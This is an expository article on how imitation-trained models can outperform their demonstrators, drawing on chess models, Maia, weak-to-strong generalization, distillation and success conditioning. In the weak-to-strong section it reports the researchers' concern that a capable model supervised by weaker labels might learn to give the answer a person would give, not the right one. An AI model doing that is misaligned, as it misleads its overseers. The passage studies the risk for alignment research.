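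Zhang and colleagues also tried two settings outside chess. Language models with 163 million to 7 billion parameters answered questions about Wikipedia passages and scored better at lower temperatures. This is consistent with voting, but nobody measured how well the people who wrote the training text would answer the same questions, so the result doesn't show whether the models outperformed them. In a simulation, five artificial experts sorted points into ten classes, each using a randomly distorted copy of the correct rule. A model trained on 10,000 of their labels outperformed the best expert when the temperature was low and the experts differed a lot from one another.

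### Why the strongest data gave no improvement

Voting can remove noise, but it can't supply knowledge that the players lack. Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure of ChessFormer 1500 to a lack of diversity. They suggest that a 1000-rated player behaves like a noisy version of a 1500-rated player, but that a 1500-rated player isn't a noisy version of a 2000-rated one.

To test this, they measured how much players' moves varied in the most common positions. They divided the entropy of the moves played in a position by its largest possible value, which gives 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if all legal moves are equally common. They sampled a million games from each training set and kept the positions with more than 100 recorded moves, about 3,000 per set. Average entropy was highest in the set capped at 1000 and lowest in the set capped at 1500.

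That agrees with their explanation, but it is weak evidence. It compares only three training sets, and the positions come from openings, early middlegames and endgames, since most others occur only once. Entropy also measures how spread out the moves are, not whether the best move is the most common. If 20% of players fall for one blunder, 15% find the best move and 5% choose each of 13 others, entropy is high but the most common move is still the blunder. Another possible explanation is that all three models hit the same limit. They have the same size and blindfold format, and at low temperature the two that improved ended at 1450 and 1500.

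Research on predicting human moves helps to explain why the level of the players matters. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that takes the 64 squares of the board as its input. It is unrelated to the ChessFormer models of Zhang and colleagues. The largest version trained on human games, with 79 million parameters, predicted the exact move a person played in 57.1% of 884,049 test positions. For weak and intermediate players, however, accuracy levelled off at around 50%, and larger networks improved it very little.

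Monroe and colleagues conclude that weak play is simple to model but inconsistent, so much of the remaining error is unavoidable. About half of weak players' moves may therefore be impossible to predict. This is not an estimate of how often they make mistakes, because players also choose differently among equally good moves. Strong play is more consistent but takes a more sophisticated model to predict, and increasing the network's size helped several times as much as it did for weak play.

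If this is right, a small model can learn most of the regular patterns in weak play, and sampling at a low temperature then discards the rest, so the model plays better than its demonstrators. Strong demonstrators' games contain less noise to discard and more to learn, so a small model trained on them may play worse than they do.

### Maia

The Maia bots that Zhang and colleagues used for calibration were also trained by imitation, and they play above the level of their data. Maia is a set of nine networks trained on human games from Lichess, one for each rating level from 1100 to 1900. According to the University of Toronto CSSLab, which runs the project, each network learned from 12 million games between players in one 100-point rating band. Maia takes the board position as its input, so it doesn't have to work out the position from a list of moves.

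In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues say that each version of Maia plays better than the players it learned from. They compare Maia 1100 to a committee of 1100-rated players who "tend to average out their idiosyncratic mistakes", although it still makes many human-like blunders. Zhang and colleagues later gave the same explanation for their models.

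The bots play against people on Lichess, so their ratings there give a direct measure. In May 2024, *maia1*, the version trained on players rated 1100 to 1199, had a rating of 1510 in rapid games, 1520 in bullet (very fast) games and 1605 in classical (slow) games. Its blitz rating in June was 1459. All four ratings are at least 260 points above those of the players it learned from.

In *Testing Maia's Puzzle Performance*, the chess blogger jk_182 gave 20,552 popular Lichess puzzles to three of the Maia networks. Maia 1100 performed like a player with a puzzle rating of 1336, Maia 1500 like one rated 1362 and Maia 1900 like one rated 1363. The networks were only 27 points apart, although the players in their training data were 800 points apart. They also chose the same move in most of the positions that jk_182 had looked at before the test. jk_182 then found that the Lichess ratings of the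 Maia 1100 and Maia 1900 bots were also within 200 points of each other.

Together with the ratings of Maia 1100, this would put Maia 1900 at about 1800 at most in any kind of game. The makers' statement that every version plays above its training range would then be false for the strongest one. That result would also match the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, in which the models trained on weaker players improved most.

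Voting may explain why the versions are so close. Players at 1100 and 1900 may mostly agree about which move looks natural, and differ in how often they play something worse. If so, a vote removes the worse moves and leaves much the same player in both cases. The CSSLab's accuracy figures partly support this. Maia 1100 predicts just over 50% of the moves of 1100-rated players, and Maia 1900, which learned from much stronger players, still predicts 46% of them. The other likely explanation, which could also be true, is that the networks share a limit. They choose moves without looking ahead, and puzzles reward looking ahead.

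Maia also provides evidence about how many errors players share. When a person makes a terrible blunder, such as leaving the queen where the opponent can take it, Maia's first choice is the same move more than 25% of the time. The CSSLab points out that this would be impossible if human play were good moves mixed with random errors, because random errors can't be predicted. In one example from Anderson and colleagues, the networks predict that players rated below about 1500 will play a tempting but wrong pawn move.

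A rate of one in four probably overstates how often an average blunder is shared, because positions with an obvious trap produce more blunders and so appear more often in the sample. It is still high enough to explain why a committee of 1100-rated players doesn't play like a master. Voting removes blunders that few of the players would make but keeps those that most would make.

### Models that play worse than their data

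Some chess models play well below the strong players they imitate. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a transformer on 16 million Lichess games in the same blindfold text format that Zhang and colleagues used. The average rating in the data was 1690, and most games were between players rated 1550 to 1900. The larger of two models, with 50 million parameters, scored 64% against Stockfish level 0, counting a draw as half a win. Karvonen rates that level at about 1300, so the usual Elo formula would put the model at about 1400.

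These figures mix two rating scales, since the 1690 comes from Lichess and the 1300 from tests between chess programs. Stockfish level 0 must be weaker than level 1, which Zhang and colleagues put at 1552 on the Lichess scale with the same time per move. That would put Karvonen's model below about 1650 on Lichess, or below about 1700 based on another run of 5,000 games, in which it scored 69.6%. The gap between the model and the data average may therefore be smaller than the difference between 1400 and 1690. Karvonen himself thinks the data average is above the model's ability, and the model can't have come near the best players in the set.

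Karvonen's model didn't do well at a low temperature either. *Mixture of Masters* (Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues, 2026) had it always choose the most likely character, which is as close to a pure vote as possible. It scored 54% against Stockfish level 0 under a harsh rule that one illegal move loses the game.

They then trained ten copies of the model further, each on the games of one grandmaster. These grandmasters are among the best and most consistent players in the world, and the average rating in the data was 2817. The ten copies scored between 58% and 66% against the same opponent, which puts even the best of them at only about 1430 on the scale where Stockfish level 0 is 1320. The five that they judged strongest averaged 77% when a program blocked illegal moves. That would be a little over 1500, still more than 1,200 points below the grandmasters.

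Each grandmaster contributed only about 1,200 to 11,000 games, so these models had little to learn from, and they had started from a model trained on amateurs. The result still qualifies the success of the chess models that outplayed their data, because it shows that voting helps only if the model has already learned what its demonstrators know. A low temperature can discard moves to which the model assigns low probability, but it can't make the model play good moves that it never learned to rate as likely.

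Frisoni and colleagues raise a different objection, that training on pooled games makes a model conservative. It gives little probability to rare but strong moves, like the winning sacrifice that only 20% of players found in the earlier example, and favors safe moves that many people would play. They built a system that switches between imitators of different grandmasters, and it scored 15 points more than Karvonen's model against Stockfish level 0. However, much of that gain came from the extra training on grandmaster games, and averaging the imitators' parameters gave a model at most 3 points worse than the switching system. The objection follows from how a vote works and is plausible in principle, but their results are weak evidence that the effect is large in practice.

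### How far the result goes

The ratings of the ChessFormer models rest on a chain of comparisons. The Maia bots are rated against people on Lichess, Stockfish against the Maia bots, and the models against Stockfish. Each link adds error. Zhang and colleagues give margins of error of about 45 points for Stockfish levels 1 and 3 and 59 for level 5. The level 5 rating is also a long extrapolation, because it is hundreds of points above any rating the Maia bots appear to have.

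ChessFormer 1000 also never played an opponent near its training level. A player rated 1450 would score about 36% against Stockfish level 1, 9% or 10% against level 3 and 2% against level 5. Most of the information about the model's strength therefore comes from the 100 games against level 1, which alone leave an uncertainty of about 70 rating points either way.

The Lichess rating scale may also drift. In the forum thread *why is there rating deflation on lichess*, the user manmanmanmanmanman claimed that all three Maia bots had lost over 100 points in three years, although their play should not have changed. The user judged this by eye from graphs, and others in the thread disagreed about whether ratings were falling. Frisoni and colleagues warn more generally that ratings from games against Stockfish shouldn't be read as ratings on online sites.

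Errors of this size are too small to explain a gain of 450 points. They matter more for ChessFormer 1300, which gained about 200, and they make it hard to tell whether ChessFormer 1500 fell short of its cap by a little or a lot. A model could also do well against a deliberately weakened computer but badly against people. Maia 1100's ratings reduce this concern because they come from games against people.

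Both ChessFormers that beat their demonstrators still ended with low ratings, at 1500 or below on a scale that Monroe and colleagues describe as running from about 500 for weak players to about 3000 for the strongest humans. Players at that level lose games through mistakes they could have avoided with more care, so a majority vote can remove many of their errors. Neither the ChessFormer models nor Maia provides an example of the same effect among masters.

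Zhang and colleagues say they have no evidence that low temperature leads to "novel abstract reasoning". They also note that extending their theory to reasoning would require dropping its assumption that the test resembles the training data.

At temperature 0, a model plays the move that it predicts the largest share of its training players would choose. After the opening, it will often be in a position that nobody has reached before, so the game as a whole can be new. The game can also have fewer mistakes than any in the data, because no single player makes the popular move every time it is right. But majority voting rules out good moves that hardly any of the players would think of.

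## Students that outperform the teachers who labelled their data

A model trained by imitation can become better than its demonstrators if it copies them imperfectly and what it fails to copy is mostly their mistakes. Researchers usually study this with two models. The teacher labels a set of examples, and the student trains on those labels without access to the correct answers. The student often becomes more accurate than the teacher.

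### Where the teacher's errors fall

Suppose a teacher sorts 1,000 emails into spam and not spam and gets 200 wrong. A student trained on these labels can recognise ten types of email, such as delivery notices and lottery offers, with 100 emails of each type. It must give every email of a type the same answer, so it fits the labels best by giving each type its most common label. The teacher is 80% accurate in every row of this table, but the student's accuracy varies.

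| Where the teacher's 200 errors fall | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 20 in each of the ten types | 100% |
| All of one type, and 100 spread evenly over the other nine | 90% |
| All of two types | 80% |
| 60 in each of three types, and 20 spread over the other seven | 70% |

The arithmetic is the same as for a majority vote, except that the student pools one teacher's answers to many similar questions instead of many people's answers to one question. Scattered errors again cancel out, and consistent errors remain. In the last row, the student makes the consistent errors more often than the teacher did.

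### Weak-to-strong generalization

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a team at OpenAI demonstrated the effect in large language models. To study how people could supervise models more capable than themselves, they used a weak model in place of the human supervisors. They trained a small model, the teacher, on correct answers, had it label new questions, and trained a larger model on those labels. They also trained the larger model on correct answers to estimate the best it could do. All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family and had already learned to predict text. The computation used for this earlier training varied by seven orders of magnitude across the family.

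The main measure is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

share recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the larger model's score after training on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling.

On 22 sets of two-option questions about text, covering subjects such as ethics and common sense, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak teachers, and the largest students often recovered more than 50%. In chess puzzles, students recovered almost nothing with the smallest teachers, but over 40% in some cases where the teacher was nearly as large as the student. Larger students recovered a smaller share. Students did worst at predicting which chatbot reply people would prefer,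 as a reward model does. They usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%.

Burns and colleagues improved on this, though no method worked in every setting. On the text questions, they added a term to the loss that rewards the student for being confident in its own answer, even when the label disagrees. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median share from about 25% to nearly 80%. In chess, they got better results by training a series of models of increasing size, each on labels from the one before. The same method gave only small gains on the text questions and none in predicting preferences.

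The students also copied some of the teacher's errors. In many cases they agreed with the teacher noticeably more often than the teacher was right, which is possible only if they repeated some of its mistakes. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had seen every training example once. On the text questions, stopping training when accuracy peaked would have raised the share recovered by 15 percentage points. But finding that peak requires correct answers, which nobody would have in the situation the experiment imitates.

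### Errors the student can predict

Burns and colleagues also made artificial teachers with the same accuracy but different kinds of errors. In one experiment, the student saw each science question as a fixed list of numbers, called features, and each teacher used only some of those features. The student could therefore imitate any of these teachers perfectly, and it did little better than they did. The researchers then randomly flipped some of the correct answers until the labels were as inaccurate as the teachers'. A student trained on these labels was far more accurate than the labels themselves.

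They also combined the two kinds of error by randomly flipping some of the labels from a teacher that used 300 features. The student ended up about as accurate as the teacher had been before the flipping, having removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

In the main experiments, the teachers gave their probabilities for the text questions and always gave their most likely move in chess, so their errors were fixed rather than random. Some of these errors averaged out only because the student found them hard to predict. When Burns and colleagues made them trivial to predict by adding a sentence with the teacher's opinion to every question, the average share recovered fell from around 0.2 to 0.002.

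The gains may not carry over to more capable students. In these experiments, larger students copied fewer of the teacher's errors than smaller ones did. But Burns and colleagues warn that a future model, trained on so much human writing, might be very good at predicting what people would say, mistakes included. Such a model could learn to give the answer a person would give instead of the right one.

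### Why a student leaves errors out

Several groups have since tried to prove when a student will outperform its teacher. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang et al., 2024) considers a student that can't fit the teacher's mistakes without getting other examples wrong. In the email example, the student would have to mislabel all 100 delivery notices to reproduce the wrong label on one, so it fits the labels better by ignoring the mistake.

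*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) explains how a student can also learn to correctly label examples that its teacher can't. Suppose the teacher recognises spam only by simple signs, such as the word "lottery", while the student can also recognise forged sender addresses. The teacher correctly labels emails that have both signs, and from these the student can learn that forged addresses indicate spam. It can then catch emails that have only a forged address. In simulations, adding the equivalent of emails with only one of the two signs did not help, because the student learns the connection from those with both.

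Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, connect the improvement to how far the student ends up from the teacher's labels. For predictions of a number, with error measured as the mean squared difference from the truth, the result has the form

student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement

where the disagreement is the mean squared difference between student and teacher. For example, two essays both deserve a mark of 5, and the teacher gives them 8 and 4. The student can't tell the essays apart, so it gives both the mark that fits the labels best, which is 6. The teacher's error is (9 + 1)/2 = 5, the disagreement is (4 + 4)/2 = 4, and the student's error is 1.

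Anyone can measure the disagreement without knowing the right answers, but the guarantee assumes that the truth is something the student could have learned. If the essays really deserved 8 and 4, the disagreement would still be 4, but the student would be worse than the teacher. Nobody can check this assumption from the labels alone. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves a similar result for predicted probabilities, again under assumptions, and warns against training the student for too long.

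Too much training is harmful because a model learns some patterns faster than others. A simple linear model trained for time t learns a fraction 1 − e^(−λt) of a pattern in the labels, where λ is larger for patterns along which the examples vary more. If the correct rule has λ = 1 and the teacher's errors have λ = 0.01, then at t = 5 the student has learned 99% of the rule and 5% of the errors. At t = 500 it has learned 99% of the errors too. Stopping early therefore keeps the student from learning most of the teacher's errors, if those errors are in the slow patterns.

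In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) calculate how far a student can outperform its teacher in a simple kind of network. In the best case, the student's error shrinks as the square of the teacher's. Ignoring constants, a teacher with an error of 0.01 could produce a student with an error of 0.0001. If training stops at a different point, the student may improve less or not at all.

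Regularisation, a penalty on large parameters during training, can have a similar effect by making exceptions harder to learn. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) analyses students trained this way. It separates the teacher's variance, the error that comes from the particular examples it trained on, from its bias, the error that would remain whichever examples it had seen. If variance makes up most of the teacher's error, a student can always achieve an error that falls faster than the teacher's as the amount of data grows. A student can also reduce bias, but under narrower conditions.

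### What the student already knew

The students of Burns and colleagues had already learned a great deal from text. The researchers think the weak labels mainly show the student which task to do, and the student then uses knowledge it already has. They count this as a weakness of the experiment, because some of that text was written by people who could do the tasks well. A model that outperforms a weak teacher in this way has not necessarily outperformed the people it first learned from.

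One of their smaller experiments partly avoids this problem. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, labelled photographs with 56.6% accuracy. The student, a network that had learned from images without category labels, reached 64.2% after training on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% after training on correct ones. It therefore closed about 42% of the gap between AlexNet's accuracy and its own accuracy with correct labels. The student had never imitated anyone who was good at the task, although it had learned which images resemble each other.

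Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied the effect in models with public parameters, using the set-up of an earlier open reproduction. They trained three students of 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels from four teachers of 1 to 3 billion, on 15 of the text tasks. These are the average scores:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
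| Teacher | 79.2% |
| Student trained on the teacher's labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on correct answers | 86.3% |

By these averages, the student recovered a little under half of the gap, which agrees with the better results of Burns and colleagues.

Goel and colleagues argue that students also learn new things from their teachers. They compared a student trained on its teacher's labels with a version of the same student trained on correct answers. On questions that the teacher got wrong and the version trained on correct answers got right, the student trained on the teacher's labels was right 71.9% of the time, and it must have relied on its own knowledge there. On questions that the teacher got right and the version trained on correct answers got wrong, it was right 42.2% of the time. Goel and colleagues credit this entirely to the teacher, which seems too strong, because the questions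 have two options and two versions of one student can differ on borderline questions for reasons unrelated to what the teacher knows.

Their other evidence is that students improved more when they and their teachers made different mistakes. The correlation between improvement and the similarity of their mistakes was −0.85, but it shrank to −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy between teacher and student, so much of the raw correlation reflects that difference.

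Goel and colleagues also compared 130 language models and found that more capable ones make more similar mistakes. If this continues, training models on each other's labels may bring smaller gains, because a student has less to learn from a teacher that makes similar mistakes.

### How many labels are too many

Most explanations of how a student outperforms its teacher rely on some advantage, such as a larger network, stronger regularisation or early stopping. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) proves that a student can do so without any of these. Both models are linear, meaning they predict a number from a weighted sum of the inputs. They have the same number of weights and train until they fit their data perfectly. The teacher learns from noisy examples, and the student learns only from the teacher's answers to m new inputs.

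If the number of training examples, m, is at least the number of weights, the student can solve for the teacher's weights exactly, so it becomes a copy. With fewer examples, many sets of weights fit the teacher's answers perfectly, and the training rule picks the smallest weights, which lose part of what the teacher learned. When m is too small, the student loses too much useful signal. It outperforms the teacher only at intermediate values of m, where it loses more noise than signal. In some cases, there are two separate ranges of m where this happens.

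Zeinalpour and Najafi find that if the student has more features than the teacher, the gain may instead depend on how many features the student has, in which case more labels help. These results are for linear models, so they show that the mechanism is possible, not that it explains the behaviour of language models.

The best evidence from language models is *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025). Distillation trains a student to match a teacher's probabilities for each next word, instead of the word a person wrote. Busbridge and colleagues trained teachers and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, on up to 512 billion tokens. Some students predicted human text better than their teachers. Zeinalpour and Najafi report that this advantage disappeared in the study as the teacher labelled more text, even when the student was much larger than the teacher.

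Burns and colleagues also expected a student trained on unlimited weak labels to imitate the teacher perfectly and recover none of the gap. With enough data, the student therefore loses its advantage over the teacher if the teacher's errors are systematic and the student can represent them, but keeps it if the errors are random. In the email example, a student with unlimited data would learn that a teacher who errs at random labels a lottery offer as spam 80% of the time. It would then always be right if it gave its most likely answer, but would err as often as the teacher if it sampled at temperature 1.

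Busbridge and colleagues also found that, with enough data or computation, a distilled model never predicts text better than one trained directly on human text. In their study, the students that beat their teachers were better at predicting what people write, which doesn't necessarily mean they write better.

Filtering the labels is another way to avoid learning the teacher's errors. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a small network that predicts from the teacher's internal state whether a label is right, so the student can train only on the labels the network rates most reliable. The network has to train on examples with known answers, so this method adds information about which outputs were good.

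### Long tasks and noisy experts

Random errors average out easily when each label is independent of the others, but in a long task, one error changes every situation that follows. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies an expert who at each step makes the right choice with probability 1 − η and otherwise follows some noise distribution. The goal is for a student trained on this noisy expert to do as well as the expert would without the noise.

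At η = 0.05, the expert completes a 100-step task without an error only 0.6% of the time. Most records therefore go wrong somewhere, and contain little evidence about what to do late in a task that has gone well so far. Let H be the number of steps, N the number of candidate models and ε the acceptable distance from the noise-free expert. If that expert always makes the same choice in the same situation, learning from records may require a number of episodes proportional to

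(1 − η)^−(H+2) × log(N) / ε

At η = 0.05, the first factor is about 190 for 100 steps and about 32,000 for 200 steps. Sriraman and colleagues prove that no method that learns only from records can avoid this exponential growth in the worst case, even if it is given an exact description of the noise. Without noise the factor is 1, which agrees with the proof by Foster and colleagues that imitating a predictable expert need not get harder as the number of steps grows.

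The alternative is on-policy distillation. The student attempts the task itself, and the teacher says what it would do at each point the student reaches. The teacher's errors no longer affect what happens next, so a student that mostly chooses correctly stays on course and collects useful labels at every step. For a method of this kind, Sriraman and colleagues prove that a number of attempts proportional to

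H² × log(N) / (ε² × (1 − η)²)

is enough. Going from 100 steps to 200 multiplies this by four, compared with about 170 for learning from records.

They tested a practical version on adding 31 numbers modulo 7, with a teacher that made a random error on 20% of tokens and wrote only random tokens after its first error. Such a teacher gets through even 31 tokens without an error only about once in 1,000 attempts. Students trained on its records learned nothing, and neither did students trained with standard on-policy distillation, even after more than a million interactions. The new version reached perfect accuracy. Unlike in the standard method, the student always picks its most likely token while practising, so random sampling doesn't lead it into situations where the teacher's advice is useless.

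In a second test, on school mathematics problems, the teacher was a language model that scored 60% at temperature 1 and 0% at temperature 4. When it taught at temperature 4, a student trained with one form of the new method solved some of the problems, while students trained with the other methods solved none. The student beat its teacher, but the noise was artificial, and lowering the teacher's temperature would have removed it. Sriraman and colleagues acknowledge that their model of noise is idealised and their experiments small.

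The proof applies to errors that occur at random. If the teacher always makes the same mistake at the same point, asking again does not correct it. The method also requires a teacher who can respond to whatever the student does. A developer can arrange this when the teacher is another model, but not when the teachers are the people who wrote the text on the web.

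## Conditioning on success, and when it selects luck

Many records include the result, such as who won a chess game or whether a program passed its tests. Success conditioning uses these results, while a majority vote uses only the demonstrators' choices. Developers collect attempts at a task, keep the ones that succeeded and train a model to imitate those. The model still learns by predicting the next step, but it also learns from outcomes, so the proof that an imitator can't beat its best demonstrator no longer applies.

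Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, describes conditioning on success as "learn to act as you would have, given that you eventually succeed". For example, language models train on their own worked solutions that reached the right answer, and robots train on practice runs that a program marked as successful.

### The rule

In the chess position from earlier, 50% of players castle, 30% push a pawn and 20% sacrifice a knight, and these moves win 50%, 40% and 100% of the time. Out of 100 games from this position, castling produces 25 wins, the pawn push 12 and the sacrifice 20, or 57 in total. A perfect imitator of the winners plays each move in proportion to its wins, so it castles 44% of the time, pushes the pawn 21% and sacrifices the knight 35%.

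The general rule follows from Bayes' theorem:

new probability of an action = old probability × success rate of the action / average success rate

A model that imitates the winners wins 65% of the time, compared with 57% for one that imitates all the players and 50% for a majority vote. Conditioning on success can therefore make a model more likely to choose a good move that few players found.

Conditioning on success can also produce a model that beats every demonstrator. Suppose Ana attacks in every position, which wins 90% of the time in open positions and 10% in closed ones. Boris always defends, with the opposite results. If the two kinds of position are equally common, each player wins 50% of the time, and so does a model that imitates both. A model that imitates only the winning games attacks in 90% of open positions and defends in 90% of closed ones, so it wins 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 10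 = 82% of the time.

The gain can also be tiny. Russo's example is a slot machine with two arms, which pay out 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, and a player who pulls each arm half the time. Conditioning on success changes the probabilities of pulling the arms to 0.495 and 0.505, which raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005. The table compares this with two pairs of arms whose success rates differ by nine percentage points.

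| Success rates of the two arms | Average before | Average after | Share of the gap to the better arm closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49.5% and 50.5% | 50% | 50.005% | 1% |
| 1% and 10% | 5.5% | 9.2% | 82% |
| 90% and 99% | 94.5% | 94.7% | 5% |

The rule depends on the ratio of an arm's success rate to the average. When success is rare, a nine-point difference can make one arm ten times as likely to succeed as the other, so nearly all the successful records come from the better arm. When success is common, most pulls of the worse arm succeed too, so their records stay in the training set.

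### Action-influence

Russo measures how much a choice matters with a quantity he calls action-influence. It is calculated separately for each situation, or state:

action-influence = (standard deviation of the success rates / mean of the success rates)²

Both terms weight each action by how often the old policy took it. A policy is the probabilities with which a player or model chooses its actions. Action-influence is 0.0001 for the arms at 49.5% and 50.5%, and 0.67 for the arms at 1% and 10%. In the chess position it is 0.148.

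His main result is that three quantities are exactly equal in every state. One is action-influence. Another is the relative improvement, meaning the rise in the success rate, divided by the old rate, from using the new policy for this one choice and the old policy afterwards. The last is the size of the change in the policy, which he measures with the chi-squared divergence:

change = Σ (new probability − old probability)² / old probability

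In the chess position, the three probabilities move from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.44, 0.21 and 0.35, a change of 0.148. The success rate rises from 57% to 65.4%, a factor of 1.148, which is 1 plus that change.

Since a square is never negative, exact success conditioning can't lower the success rate in any state. Russo also proves that using the new policy at every step gains at least as much as changing one choice. When the method fails, it leaves the policy almost unchanged. Developers can detect this by comparing the new model's probabilities with the old model's on the successful records they already have, without running the new model.

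For a task with many steps, the improvement is approximately the sum of the action-influence over the states in a successful record. Most choices in a chess game probably resemble the arms at 49.5% and 50.5%, because several moves are about equally good. Forty such choices would raise a 50% win rate only to about 50.2%. A single position like the one with the winning sacrifice would add far more than all forty.

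These results describe a perfect imitator of the successful attempts. Russo limits how far a real imitator's success rate can be from the perfect one's. If chance plays no part in what happens after each action, as when a model adds words to a text, the difference is at most √(Δ/2), where Δ is the real imitator's extra loss on a whole successful record. An extra loss of 0.02 could therefore lower the success rate by up to 10 percentage points, which is more than success conditioning gains in many cases.

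### Rare actions and repeated rounds

Because a success rate can't exceed 100%, conditioning on success can multiply an action's probability by at most one over the average success rate. Suppose players win half their games on average from some position, and one player in a thousand finds a move there that always wins. Two in a thousand of the winners made that move, so a model conditioned on winning will still almost never play it.

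Many reinforcement learning methods also limit how much a policy can change, but they measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which allows larger changes. Russo compares the highest probability a policy can give an action under a fixed limit. If the action's original probability was δ, this maximum is proportional to √δ for the chi-squared divergence and to 1/log(1/δ) for one form of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Ignoring constants, an action with a one-in-a-million chance could rise to a probability of 0.001 under the first and 0.07 under the second.

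Repeating the process helps. The model makes new attempts, developers keep the successes, and the model trains on those. In a single choice with fixed success rates, the probability of an action after k rounds is proportional to

old probability × (success rate)^k

Repeated success conditioning raises an action's success rate to a power, whereas lowering the temperature does this to its popularity. In the chess position, the probability of the sacrifice rises from 20% to 35% after one round of conditioning, 54% after two and 91% after five. With the two arms that succeed 1% and 10% of the time, the model chooses the better one 99% of the time after two rounds. With the arms at 49.5% and 50.5%, reaching that level takes 230 rounds.

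Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, prove that under fairly general conditions the process approaches the best policy that uses only actions the starting policy sometimes took, since an action with probability zero stays at zero. For tasks with many steps, the number of rounds their proof requires can grow very quickly as the acceptable distance from that policy shrinks. This is a worst-case bound, so real tasks may need far fewer. Brun and Sun point out that the slow pace has the advantage that the model's behaviour doesn't change drastically between rounds.

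Russo shows that if the model collects new attempts after every small update, success conditioning becomes a standard form of policy-gradient training, which is a kind of reinforcement learning on outcomes.

### Asking for a high score

Developers can keep failures in the training data and label every record with how well it turned out. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) does this with the kind of network used for language models. Before each action, the training sequence includes the return-to-go, the total reward from that point to the end. If a game's three moves earned 2, 0 and 3 points, the return-to-go would be 5 before the first move, 3 before the second and 3 before the third. The model learns to predict the action from the return-to-go and the situation.

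To use the model, someone chooses a target, such as 5 points. The model predicts what a player who went on to score that much would do, without estimating how good any action is. A program carries out the predicted action and lowers the target by any points earned, and then the model predicts the next action.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) reports that the Decision Transformer averaged 74.7 on nine standard simulated movement tasks, against 47.7 for plain imitation and 54.2 for a leading method that estimates the value of each action. It also reports that a small ordinary network, given the same kind of target, matched the Decision Transformer on most of these tasks, so the improvement seems to come more from the target than from the transformer.

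*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a low target score can make the model imitate mediocre records, while a very high one may be unlike anything in the data. *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026) reports that users generally set the first target above the theoretical maximum score. No record is labeled with such a score, so the result depends on how the model extrapolates.

Conditioning on success doesn't always make a model choose the optimal action, even if it imitates perfectly and has unlimited data. In the example with two nearly equal arms, such a model pulls the better one only 50.5% of the time. So Chen and colleagues' statement that their model "simply outputs the optimal actions" can't be true in general.

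### Lucky records

A successful record may contain good choices, good luck or both. The model can copy the choices but can't reproduce the luck.

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives an example with three actions, which the players in the data choose equally often. One always gives a reward of 1. Another is a gamble that gives 1 half the time but loses enough otherwise to average −2.5. The third is a gamble that averages −5.

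Suppose someone asks the model for a reward of exactly 1. In the data, every player who took the sure reward got 1, and so did half of those who took the better gamble. Two-thirds of the matching records therefore show the sure action and one-third show the gamble. A model that imitates them averages

(2/3 × 1) + (1/3 × −2.5) = −0.17

although it could have had 1 every time. More data wouldn't help, because the matching records would contain the same proportion of lucky gamblers. In the experiment, the best result from conditioning on the reward was −0.02.

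The average in the data is about −2.2, so the model still does much better than the players it learned from. It does worse than they do only if the target favours the wrong action. For example, if the target were a prize that only the worst gamble can pay, every matching record would contain that gamble, and the model would average −5.

Paster and colleagues also tested two games. In their version of Connect Four, the opponent plays perfectly except that it has a 20% chance of failing to place a piece in the rightmost column when it should. Half of the recorded games come from a nearly perfect player. The other half come from a player who puts every piece in the rightmost column and wins only if the opponent fails to block. Both kinds of player appear among the winners.

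As a simplified example, suppose the strong player always wins and the hopeful one wins a fifth of the time. Then five-sixths of the wins come from the strong player. A model that chooses between their styles in those proportions wins 5/6 + (1/6 × 1/5) ≈ 87% of its games, which is better than the 60% average in the data but worse than the strong player.

Paster and colleagues report inconsistent results for the Decision Transformer. They score a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. They write that conditioning on the return never averaged more than 0.2, or about 60% wins, but their main results table lists the Decision Transformer's average as 0.8. A simpler network with the same kind of target scored 0.24. Both Decision Transformer figures are below the 0.99 that their own method reached.

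The other game was a version of 2048, a puzzle in which the player merges matching tiles and new ones appear at random. The player wins by making a tile worth 128. The model conditioned on winning won a little under 60% of the time, whether it trained on 5% of the records or on all five million steps. The method that estimates the value of each action won 70% of the time, and the method Paster and colleagues propose won 81%.

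### Conditioning on expected return

Their method, ESPER, replaces the reward in each record with the average reward of records that show similar behaviour. In the gambling example, it would put the records into three groups, one for each action, and label them −5, −2.5 and 1. A lucky gambler's record in the second group is then labelled −2.5. When someone asks the model for a reward of 1, only the records of the sure action match.

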